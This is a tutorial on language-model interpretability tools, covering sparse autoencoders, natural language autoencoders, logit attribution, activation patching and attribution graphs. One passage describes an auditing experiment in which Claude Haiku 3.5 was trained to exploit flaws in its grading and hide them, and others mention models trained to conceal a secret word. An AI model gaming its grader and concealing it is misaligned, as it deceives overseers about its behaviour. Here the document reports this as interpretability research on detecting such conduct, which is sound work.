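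The overlapping dots were a poor guide to whether GPT-2 could distinguish the word's meanings. GPT-2 can't use clues that come after the word, and its vectors have to help predict the next token as well as represent the current word. Scott and colleagues copied late-layer states at an ambiguous word from one context into another and found that the model's predictions changed accordingly, even though the states were similar by cosine distance.

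## Colouring text by features and describing activations in words

A scatter plot takes each activation out of its sentence, so the reader has to hover over dots to find out what they are. Colouring the text keeps the two together. The software takes the dot product of each token's activation with a chosen direction d,

s_t = d · x_t,

and shades the token by the result, for example blue for positive values and red for negative ones. The hard part is choosing a direction.

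### One direction at a time

The Residual Stream Viewer, an online tool for GPT-2 small, starts with the principal components of each layer. The eighth component of the first layer seems to have auxiliary verbs such as "is", "has" and "should" at one end and proper nouns at the other. Users can paste in text to test a guess like this, mix components with sliders, and save a direction with a description for others to find.

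If the colour shifts steadily from red to blue through a text, the direction probably tracks position in the text. As with maps, a component can match a recognisable property of the text without the model using it.

The first axis of the "bank" map can colour any other text, such as the sentence about the cat:

```python
x = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"][0]         # one state per token
x = x / x.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
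scores = (x - mean) @ axes[0]             # one number per token
```

As on a map, it's best to leave out the first token.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron also defines a direction, along one axis of the MLP's activations, but colouring text by its activation often highlights passages unrelated to each other. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

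The usual explanation is superposition. A model can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once, but each neuron then takes part in many combinations.

Neurons can respond to unrelated things even without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in the first two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires in two situations.

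### Turning an activation into a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better directions. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes a strength f_i for each feature, and the decoder adds up the feature directions d_i in those proportions:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. W_e, b_e, b_d and the directions are all learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

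loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and the dictionary has three features, for river banks, money banks and snow banks. For simplicity, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with b_d = 0 and every entry of b_e equal to −0.2. For the activation x = (2, 0.5), the encoder computes:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | After subtracting 0.2 | Strength after ReLU |
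|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Money | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Snow | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −1.8 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. A display of active features would show only "river, 1.8" and omit the 0.5 in the second coordinate, though later layers of the model might use it.

The example also shows why the features have to be sparse. Adding one unit each of river and money gives (0.4, 0.8), for which the encoder returns a strength of only 0.2 for each, because the two directions partly cancel. A space with thousands of coordinates has much more room, but overlapping features still interfere.

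Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and mostly analysed one with 4,096. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the loss rewards readable features. Someone therefore has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

### What a feature page shows

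Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in many public dictionaries. The most important part of the page is the list of passages that activate the feature, with stronger shading on tokens where the feature is more active. For example, on the page for feature 10361 in a dictionary for layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the shading falls on words to do with absence.

The strongest examples come first but may not be typical, so weaker ones are worth reading too. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the examples for each feature in this dictionary into four bands by strength and took five from each. They describe feature 10361 as easy to misjudge, because many of its examples express absence indirectly, as in "citation omitted".

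Feature pages also list the words that the feature promotes. For a feature in the residual stream, one can find these words by multiplying its direction by the unembedding, W_U d_i, which is the logit lens applied to a direction. In early and middle layers, the list is therefore no more reliable than the logit lens, even if the examples make the feature's meaning clear.

A language model writes the automatic label, a short phrase, after seeing some of the examples. Other programs then score the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced five scoring methods, and Kim and colleagues use three of them. For the detection score, a language model reads the label and guesses which passages activate the feature. For the fuzz score, it guesses whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. For the embedding score,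 a text encoder compares the label with the passages. Random guessing would score 0.5 on all three.

Labels depend heavily on the prompt given to the labelling model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia's staff labelled the neurons of a model trained only on Python. The standard method gave labels like "snippets of code", while a prompt written for Python gave "for loop and its iterable". Negative activations also had a meaning in this model, so its pages show the most negative examples beside the most positive. One neuron was most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted".

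### Starting from a prompt or from a feature

A feature dictionary can show which features are active on a prompt, or all the text in a corpus that activates one feature. Bricken and colleagues published 25 texts showing all the features that are active on each token and, separately, examples for each feature.

Starting from the prompt makes sense for someone with a behaviour to explain, because it narrows the dictionary down immediately. Kim and colleagues say that typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on a given input. With 16,384 features, that leaves up to 163 at each token, which is still a long list. A second prompt shortens it further. For "He walked to the river bank" and "He wrote to the central bank", one can drop the features that are equally strong at " bank" in both sentences and read what remains. (Attribution graphs go a step further and link active features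 across layers.)

Readers can then use the corpus view to check the labels in that list. If a feature labelled "rivers" is active at " bank", its page may show that it responds to any natural landscape, or to the word "river" one token earlier. Someone who only reads the labels on a coloured prompt will not notice this.

### Wrong labels and 16,384 pages to check

*DECODE* presents a tool for finding out how often feature labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues collected labels from three language models for all 16,384 features of the Gemma dictionary. Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours inspecting features and sorting them into five categories. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

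| Category | What went wrong | Features, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no common pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

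By this count, labels describe only 45 to 51% of the features well. Most failures come from the dictionary rather than the labelling model, so a better labelling prompt would not fix them.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the researchers each labelled only 85 to 106 features by hand and the classifier labelled the rest. On a reference set of 233 features, the researchers' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight. The reference set contains many difficult cases, and one of the tool's developers made the final decisions about it with help from a language model. The conclusion that noisy features are the main problem is better supported, since all three researchers reached it separately.

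When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with fixed thresholds on the automatic scores, the procedure identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well explained. The researchers identified 67 to 87%. A good automatic score on a feature page is therefore weak evidence that the label is meaningful.

Comparing the pages for different features can reveal errors that no single page shows. One researcher found that feature 13143 responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 responds to "state". Each label looked accurate on its own, but together the pages showed that the first feature covers every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary boundary. Anyone using feature 13143 to detect "sta" words would miss "state", one of the most common.

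Kim and colleagues note that Neuronpedia offers little guidance on which of its thousands of features to inspect. *DECODE* first suggests typical features from different parts of the dictionary, then those its classifier classifies with the least confidence, and finally those on which several classifiers disagree. This helps with auditing a whole dictionary but isn't needed for investigating one behaviour, because the prompt already narrows down which features are worth checking.

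The study also suggests reading the examples before the label. One researcher read the summaries of the labels first, saw "missing" for feature 10361, and rejected the label after finding few literal matches. He or she reversed the decision after noticing the paraphrases. The same happened with two other features. The two researchers who started with the examples did not have this problem, though three people are too few to establish much.

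### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can only describe an activation with the features in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

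Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its last state into the reconstruction. If h is the original activation and z the description, training minimises

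L = average over h and z of ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h),

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the ones that lead to a better reconstruction earn a higher reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

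FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In early runs, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. After this stage the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so the two models probably don't rely much on a hidden code.

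### What the descriptions have revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is a good case for a view that needs no hypothesis, because it's hard to think of a question that would have led the researchers directly to the faulty data.

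Another example shows that the descriptions can be causally connected to the output. When Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description at the preceding line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's state. This worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

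The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a system prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and the model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Šekrst and Geld accept that this result connects the state to the choice, but they object to calling the state a belief, since a representation of the instructions would respond the same way. The experiment is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setting on Anthropic's public service.

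### False details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), cites one that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that doesn't contain it. For a text about Korean historical records, another description names a chronicle that the text doesn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme are more often correct than specific ones, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes. Removing a true statement damages the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy for checking individual statements.

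*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the statements in the descriptions.

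Those percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. A correct statement about what the model is going to write next can count as unsupported, because the text so far doesn't contain it. But many statements are wrong. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The description has the right theme, and two of the invented surnames resemble the real one, which may be why they help the reconstructor.

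Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three open models and found that false and unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. The two groups used different models and scoring methods, so the trend is uncertain, but neither found that more training makes the descriptions more truthful.

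Šekrst and Geld explain that a good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it describes the activation accurately, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. Results from a closely related method support this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than the method did. Lek and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Turner in which natural language autoencoders with different starting descriptions reached similar accuracy, although some descriptions were much less plausible than others.

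Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for narrowing down the range of activations it could refer to, whereas the original method rewards only a good single guess. False statements still increase during Flow-NLA's training, but less than with the original method.

### Whether a description adds anything to the prompt

A description that only repeats what the prompt says can be accurate but useless. The verbaliser might recover the text from the activation and then comment on it, as any language model could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full prompt would probably do well on all five of their main tests, so those tests can't show whether the verbaliser is doing this.

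*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared earlier methods of this kind with a language model that saw only the text. On tasks that involve extracting facts from a passage, the text-only model did as well or better. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) likewise say that activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation, are hard to evaluate because they may recover the text.

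A better test uses models trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran this test on models that other researchers had trained. The NLA descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of token positions. This is fairly good evidence, but the word might be guessable from the hints alone.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original model in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. When both models process the same text, subtraction removes much of what comes from the text alone. The secret word still appeared in the descriptions for most of the models they tested, which suggests that the descriptions do more than restate the prompt.

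Anthropic's auditing experiment is more ambiguous. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers were graded, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An automated investigator without access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge, which may not have come from the activation. However, NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits of the model but not the flaws in grading, which suggests that the activation does matter.

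These results show that descriptions can sometimes reveal more than the prompt does, mostly in models trained to hide something. For an ordinary prompt, the sensible control is to give the text alone to a capable language model and ask what the studied model might be representing. If its answer matches the NLA's description, the description has added little. CHIVE, a benchmark that Lek and colleagues cite, similarly tests whether tools such as NLAs help predict a model's behaviour beyond what its prompt reveals.

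### What each view needs beforehand

| View | What has to exist first | Work for each activation |
|---|---|---|
| Text coloured by a principal component | Activations from a set of texts | One dot product |
| Text coloured by features | An SAE for that model and layer, and labels for its features | One pass through the encoder |
| Description in words | A verbaliser for that model and layer | About 500 generated tokens |

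Few newcomers will train an SAE or an NLA themselves. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. So their choice of model depends on which SAEs and NLAs others have released. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list new SAEs for eight Qwen and Olmo models, each for a single middle layer. They also offer public NLAs for layer 41 of the Gemma model and layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

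Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused NLAs without retraining on lightly modified versions of the models they were trained on, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. Lin and Chanin gave SAE feature directions to the Gemma verbaliser and got passable labels for some of them, although they don't know why this works. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a model trained specifically to label SAE features, which needs no example passages.

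Describing every token of a 100-token paragraph at one layer produces around 50,000 tokens of text, far more than most people want to read. A lens grid or a list of active features takes little enough compute to run on the whole paragraph first, and can show which few tokens are worth describing. Neuronpedia allows 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens each, which is ample for describing those few.

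## Tracing which parts of the model produced an output

A feature label or written description suggests what an activation represents, but not which parts of the model produced the output. Several views trace an output back to its sources. They define a contribution differently, so it helps to compare them on one small task.

The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with " Mary", who receives the drink, not " John", who gives it. GPT-2 small can do this kind of task, called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that performs it. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* recovers the outline of that circuit with quick, general methods.

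The demo uses eight prompts, made from four sentences in two versions each. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" the right answer is " Mary". In the other version Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is " John". The score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averages 3.55, so the right name is typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.55). Scores for single prompts range from 1.7 to 5.8.

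Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes anything that raises both equally, such as signals that the next word is a name. Using both versions of each sentence also cancels the constant bias towards John over Mary.

### Direct logit attribution

The last state of the residual stream is the sum of everything the model has added to it, so a logit can be split into one part per component. Let u_right and u_wrong be the unembedding's vectors for the two names, and σ the standard deviation that the final normalisation divides by. Once the software has folded the learned scaling into the unembedding and subtracted the mean from every component's output,

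logit difference = h_L · (u_right − u_wrong) / σ

contribution of c = c · (u_right − u_wrong) / σ,

where c is the vector that one head, MLP or embedding adds at the last token. (The formula leaves out the constant for each name, which cancels over the eight prompts.) This method is direct logit attribution. In the demo, the formula gives 3.552, which matches the model's actual output.

Normalisation complicates this because σ depends on the whole sum. The method takes σ from the actual run and divides every component by it. That works for splitting up a result the model has already produced, but removing a component would also change σ. When the demo removed one important head, σ fell by about 4%.

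A bar chart with one bar per attention layer and MLP shows that almost all of the useful contribution comes from attention layer 9, counting from 0. Attention layers 10 and 11 push towards the wrong name, and the MLPs contribute little. This makes sense for a task that mostly involves moving a name from one position to another.

Splitting the attention layers into heads gives a 12 × 12 grid. With a model loaded through the older `HookedTransformer`, the calculation takes four lines:

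```python
# answer_tokens holds the right and the wrong name for each prompt
heads = cache.stack_head_results(layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)
heads = cache.apply_ln_to_stack(heads, layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)   # divide by σ
u = model.tokens_to_residual_directions(answer_tokens)
grid = (heads * (u[:, 0] - u[:, 1])).sum(-1).mean(-1).reshape(12, 12)
```

Only a few of the 144 cells stand out. Head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) contributes 2.99, and L9H6 is also strongly positive. L10H7 and L11H10 are strongly negative, and L10H7 alone makes the wrong name seven times as likely. L9H9's contribution is 84% of the total, but such percentages mean little when some heads contribute negatively, because the positive contributions then add up to more than the total.

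The strongest positive and negative heads all attend from the last token to the right name. The positive ones, called name movers, probably copy that name to the output, while the negative ones suppress it. But the grid doesn't show why a name mover attends to " Mary" instead of " John", because a head that helps with that choice without writing a name has a contribution close to zero.

### Activation patching

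Activation patching can find such heads. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which in the demo differ only in who gives the object. On the corrupted prompts the model prefers the other name, so the logit difference, still scored with the clean prompt's answer, is −3.55. The program reruns the corrupted prompt, swaps in one activation from the clean run, and computes

recovery = (patched logit difference + 3.55) / 7.10.

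A recovery of 0 means the activation made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean result completely. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

The standard picture is a heat map with token positions on the horizontal axis and layers on the vertical axis. In the demo, each cell shows how much of the logit difference is restored by patching the residual stream at one position, at the start of one layer. With 15 tokens and 12 layers, the map takes 180 runs. In the early layers, the only position that matters is the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token. Patching the most effective cell restores almost the full logit difference.

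Much of the map's clean appearance follows from the design. The two prompts are identical before the giver's name, which is the eleventh token, so the first ten columns (120 of the 180 cells) must be zero. The bottom row is also fixed in advance. Patching the giver's position before the first layer amounts to changing the word, so the recovery there must be exactly 1. The informative part of the map shows when the information leaves the giver's position and where it goes.

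Patching each attention layer's output shows that layers 7 and 8 matter at the last token, although their direct logit attribution is small. Among the MLPs, only the first one matters much. The demo suggests that this has little to do with the task and is generally true of GPT-2 small, whose first MLP seems to act as an extension of the embedding.

The demo then patches single heads, first their whole output and then only their attention pattern or only their values. This separates where a head attends from what it copies.

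| Heads | Large direct contribution? | What matters when patched | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | No | Attention pattern | From the giver's name to its first mention, or to the token after that |
| L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | No | Values | From the last token to the giver's name |
| L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | Yes | Attention pattern | From the last token to the right name |

The heat map of value patches was hard to read on its own, but a scatter plot of value patches against output patches made the groups obvious.

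These results suggest that the early heads detect that the giver's name has occurred before, and the middle heads carry this information to the last token. There, it seems to make the late heads attend less to the repeated name and more to the other one. One of the early heads, L5H5, is the induction head that scored highest on repeated random tokens. This mechanism broadly agrees with Redwood's much more careful analysis, though the quick methods missed the weaker heads and a group of backup heads that take over if a name mover fails.

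Patching can't detect components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. Both prompts mention the same people in the same order, and in both the next word should be a name. A head that only detects that a name should follow would produce similar output in both runs, so patching it would change little. Trying several corrupted prompts helps, such as one that reverses the first two names. Earlier work on factual recall instead added random noise to the subject's embedding, which needs no second sentence but may disrupt the model in unrelated ways.

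Patching also doesn't show how the components are connected. The order of events above is still a hypothesis based on the patching results and the attention patterns.

Each cell needs its own forward pass, which is trivial for GPT-2 small but not for a long prompt in a large model. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, the first heat map alone would take 80,000 passes. Attribution patching estimates every cell at once from a gradient:

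change in logit difference ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the logit difference.

Attribution patching, which approximates activation patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass. According to TransformerLens, the approximation is good for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. It is therefore least reliable for a map of the residual stream, which is usually the first map people want to draw.

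### Sensitivity maps and flow diagrams

A sensitivity heat map shows how much a tiny change in each earlier state would affect a state the user picks, such as the one at token 10 after layer 5. It needs only one prompt. The effects are computed from the Jacobians for that prompt, whereas the J-lens averages Jacobians over many texts.

To draw the map, the program has to reduce each cell's Jacobian to one number. One simple way is to take the gradient of the chosen state's length with respect to the earlier state and sum it over the earlier state's coordinates. A single backward pass computes this number for every cell. The map shows the numbers as brightness and draws no edges between cells.

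The activation vector's length is a questionable choice, because later layers normalise most of it away. Using the logit difference instead would at least connect the map to a question. Tiny changes can also be misleading. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change hardly affects that attention, though replacing the token might change the answer.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws a graph on the same grid of tokens and layers. It starts from a prediction and works down, keeping only the attention edges and MLPs whose importance is above a threshold, which users can change to make the graph denser or sparser. The importance score, from a method by Ferrando and Voita, estimates how much each addition contributed to the state it went into.

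Clicking an edge shows which head is mostly responsible for it. The tool plots the head's contributions beside its attention weights. Clicking an MLP lists the neurons that contributed most, which may not be the most active ones. In one example, the small model OPT-125m must complete the end year of a war that began in 1732, and an MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

Tufanov and colleagues say their tool is 100 times faster than typical patching methods, and it needs no contrasting prompt. But the graph isn't specific to a choice between two answers. For the sentence about Mary and John, it would include anything that contributed substantially to the last state, even if it only made the model expect a name.

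Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, use a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band represents the amount of flow. The widths come from vector lengths. If an attention layer adds a vector a to a state x, then

attention's share = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖x‖),

and the MLP's share follows the same rule. Starting from the top, the program splits the flow at each layer and divides the attention share among the earlier tokens according to the attention weights, averaged over all heads. For example, if a has length 20 and x has length 60, attention gets 25% of the flow. A token with an average weight of 0.4 then receives 10%.

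This rule can make unimportant things look large. Two long vectors that cancel each other out would both get wide bands. In GPT-2 small, the diagram would also show a wide band leading to the attention sink at the first token, which usually adds very little. Users can instead base the widths on how similar the vectors are when read as words, and they can hide all but the largest attention edges.

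Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a Mistral model that reversed 13843234 as 43234381, swapping an 8 and a 3. One of the last MLPs produced an 8 at the right place, but it supplied only 1.7% of the flow, compared with at least 1.8% for the other parts of that layer. They suspect that the model computed the right digit and then lost it, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points is very weak support for this. When they inserted the embedding for 8 into the model's state, the two digits came out in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the state at that point affects the answer, but it doesn't explain the original mistake.

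### Attribution graphs

The edges in these diagrams don't show what information they carry. The nodes in an attribution graph are features, so a reader can follow a chain of recognisable steps from the prompt to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tested it on an 18-layer research model and Claude Haiku 3.5.

#### Replacing the MLPs

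The nonlinear function in an MLP makes it hard to divide the MLP's output among its inputs. The method therefore replaces each MLP with features from a transcoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an SAE reproduces an activation, while a transcoder imitates what the MLP does to its input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

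f_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} f_k.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream that the features of layer ℓ read, W_ℓ and D_{k→ℓ} are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, produce shorter graphs because models often repeat the same information in one layer after another. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide a real interaction, since the Copenhagen and Denmark features in the longer graph reinforced each other from layer to layer.

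The model with every MLP replaced is called the replacement model. The largest one for the research model has 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.

That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed vectors and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. On that prompt, the local model's output matches the original model's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

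#### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the most likely next tokens. The weight of an edge from feature s to node t is

A(s → t) = f_s × w(s → t),

where f_s is the feature's strength and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes between the two. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that freezing the attention patterns leaves the OV circuits in place, so information can still move between tokens.

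A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Edges into an output token work like direct logit attribution, with features in place of heads and MLPs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the program ignores their signs and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. It then multiplies along each path. If a feature provides 0.6 of an output token's input and a word provides half of that feature's input, the path from the word has a strength of 0.3. Adding up paths of every length gives

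B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A is now the table of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes were left, compared with 236 at a threshold of 95%.

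The researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. The simple diagrams in publications show supernodes, and another researcher might have grouped the features differently.

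#### How a model writes "DAG"

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

The graph has a main path for each of the three words. Features for a word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, and these activate features for "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent being inside an acronym that starts with N. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

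To test the graph, the researchers set the features in one supernode to the negative of their normal values and measured the effect on the other supernodes. As the graph predicts, suppressing a word also suppressed the features for its first letter, and the features for "DA" responded to suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics". Suppressing the single feature for A in second place barely affected the output until the researchers made the change five times as strong.

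These tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced it. Only the effects further along the path could plausibly fail. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. A broader check across 20 prompts is more convincing. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, though predictions became much less accurate many layers after a change.

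#### Graphs built from ablations

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* uses a more direct method that needs only SAEs. Its program removes one feature at a time and draws edges to the features in the next layer that change most. For "Copyright (C", it found four paths, which seemed to concern parentheses, acronyms and, in two cases, words starting with C.

The author tested each path by removing it in a new sentence, and also removed a control path of the same size. Removing the parenthesis path cut the probability of a closing bracket from 42.2% to about zero, while removing the control lowered it by 3 points. The acronym path passed a similar test. For both C-word paths, however, removing the control reduced the top prediction about as much as removing the path, so there is little reason to trust those labels. Removing every feature outside a path ruined the output, so none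 of the four is a complete explanation.

#### How often the graphs are satisfying

Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about 25% of the prompts they tried, according to a summary on Knowledge Atlas, a website of research notes. The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. Still, a newcomer can expect most graphs to be less clear than the one for "DAG".

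An important limitation of attribution graphs is that they treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct.

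Errors can also hide the mechanism. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Claude Haiku 3.5, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, so explaining why the model answers a question can require a feature that isn't in the graph. Comparing a prompt that contains a known name with one that contains an invented name can reveal the missing feature.

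#### Attention and more models

Kamath and colleagues added QK attribution to the graphs in July 2025. The OpenMOSS research group has since replaced the attention layers too, using sparse attention features, each with its own node. Selecting one of these nodes brings up a list of the feature pairs that made it attend from one position to another. Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia can generate such graphs for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. These graphs address the biggest gap in the original method, but so far only for a small model.

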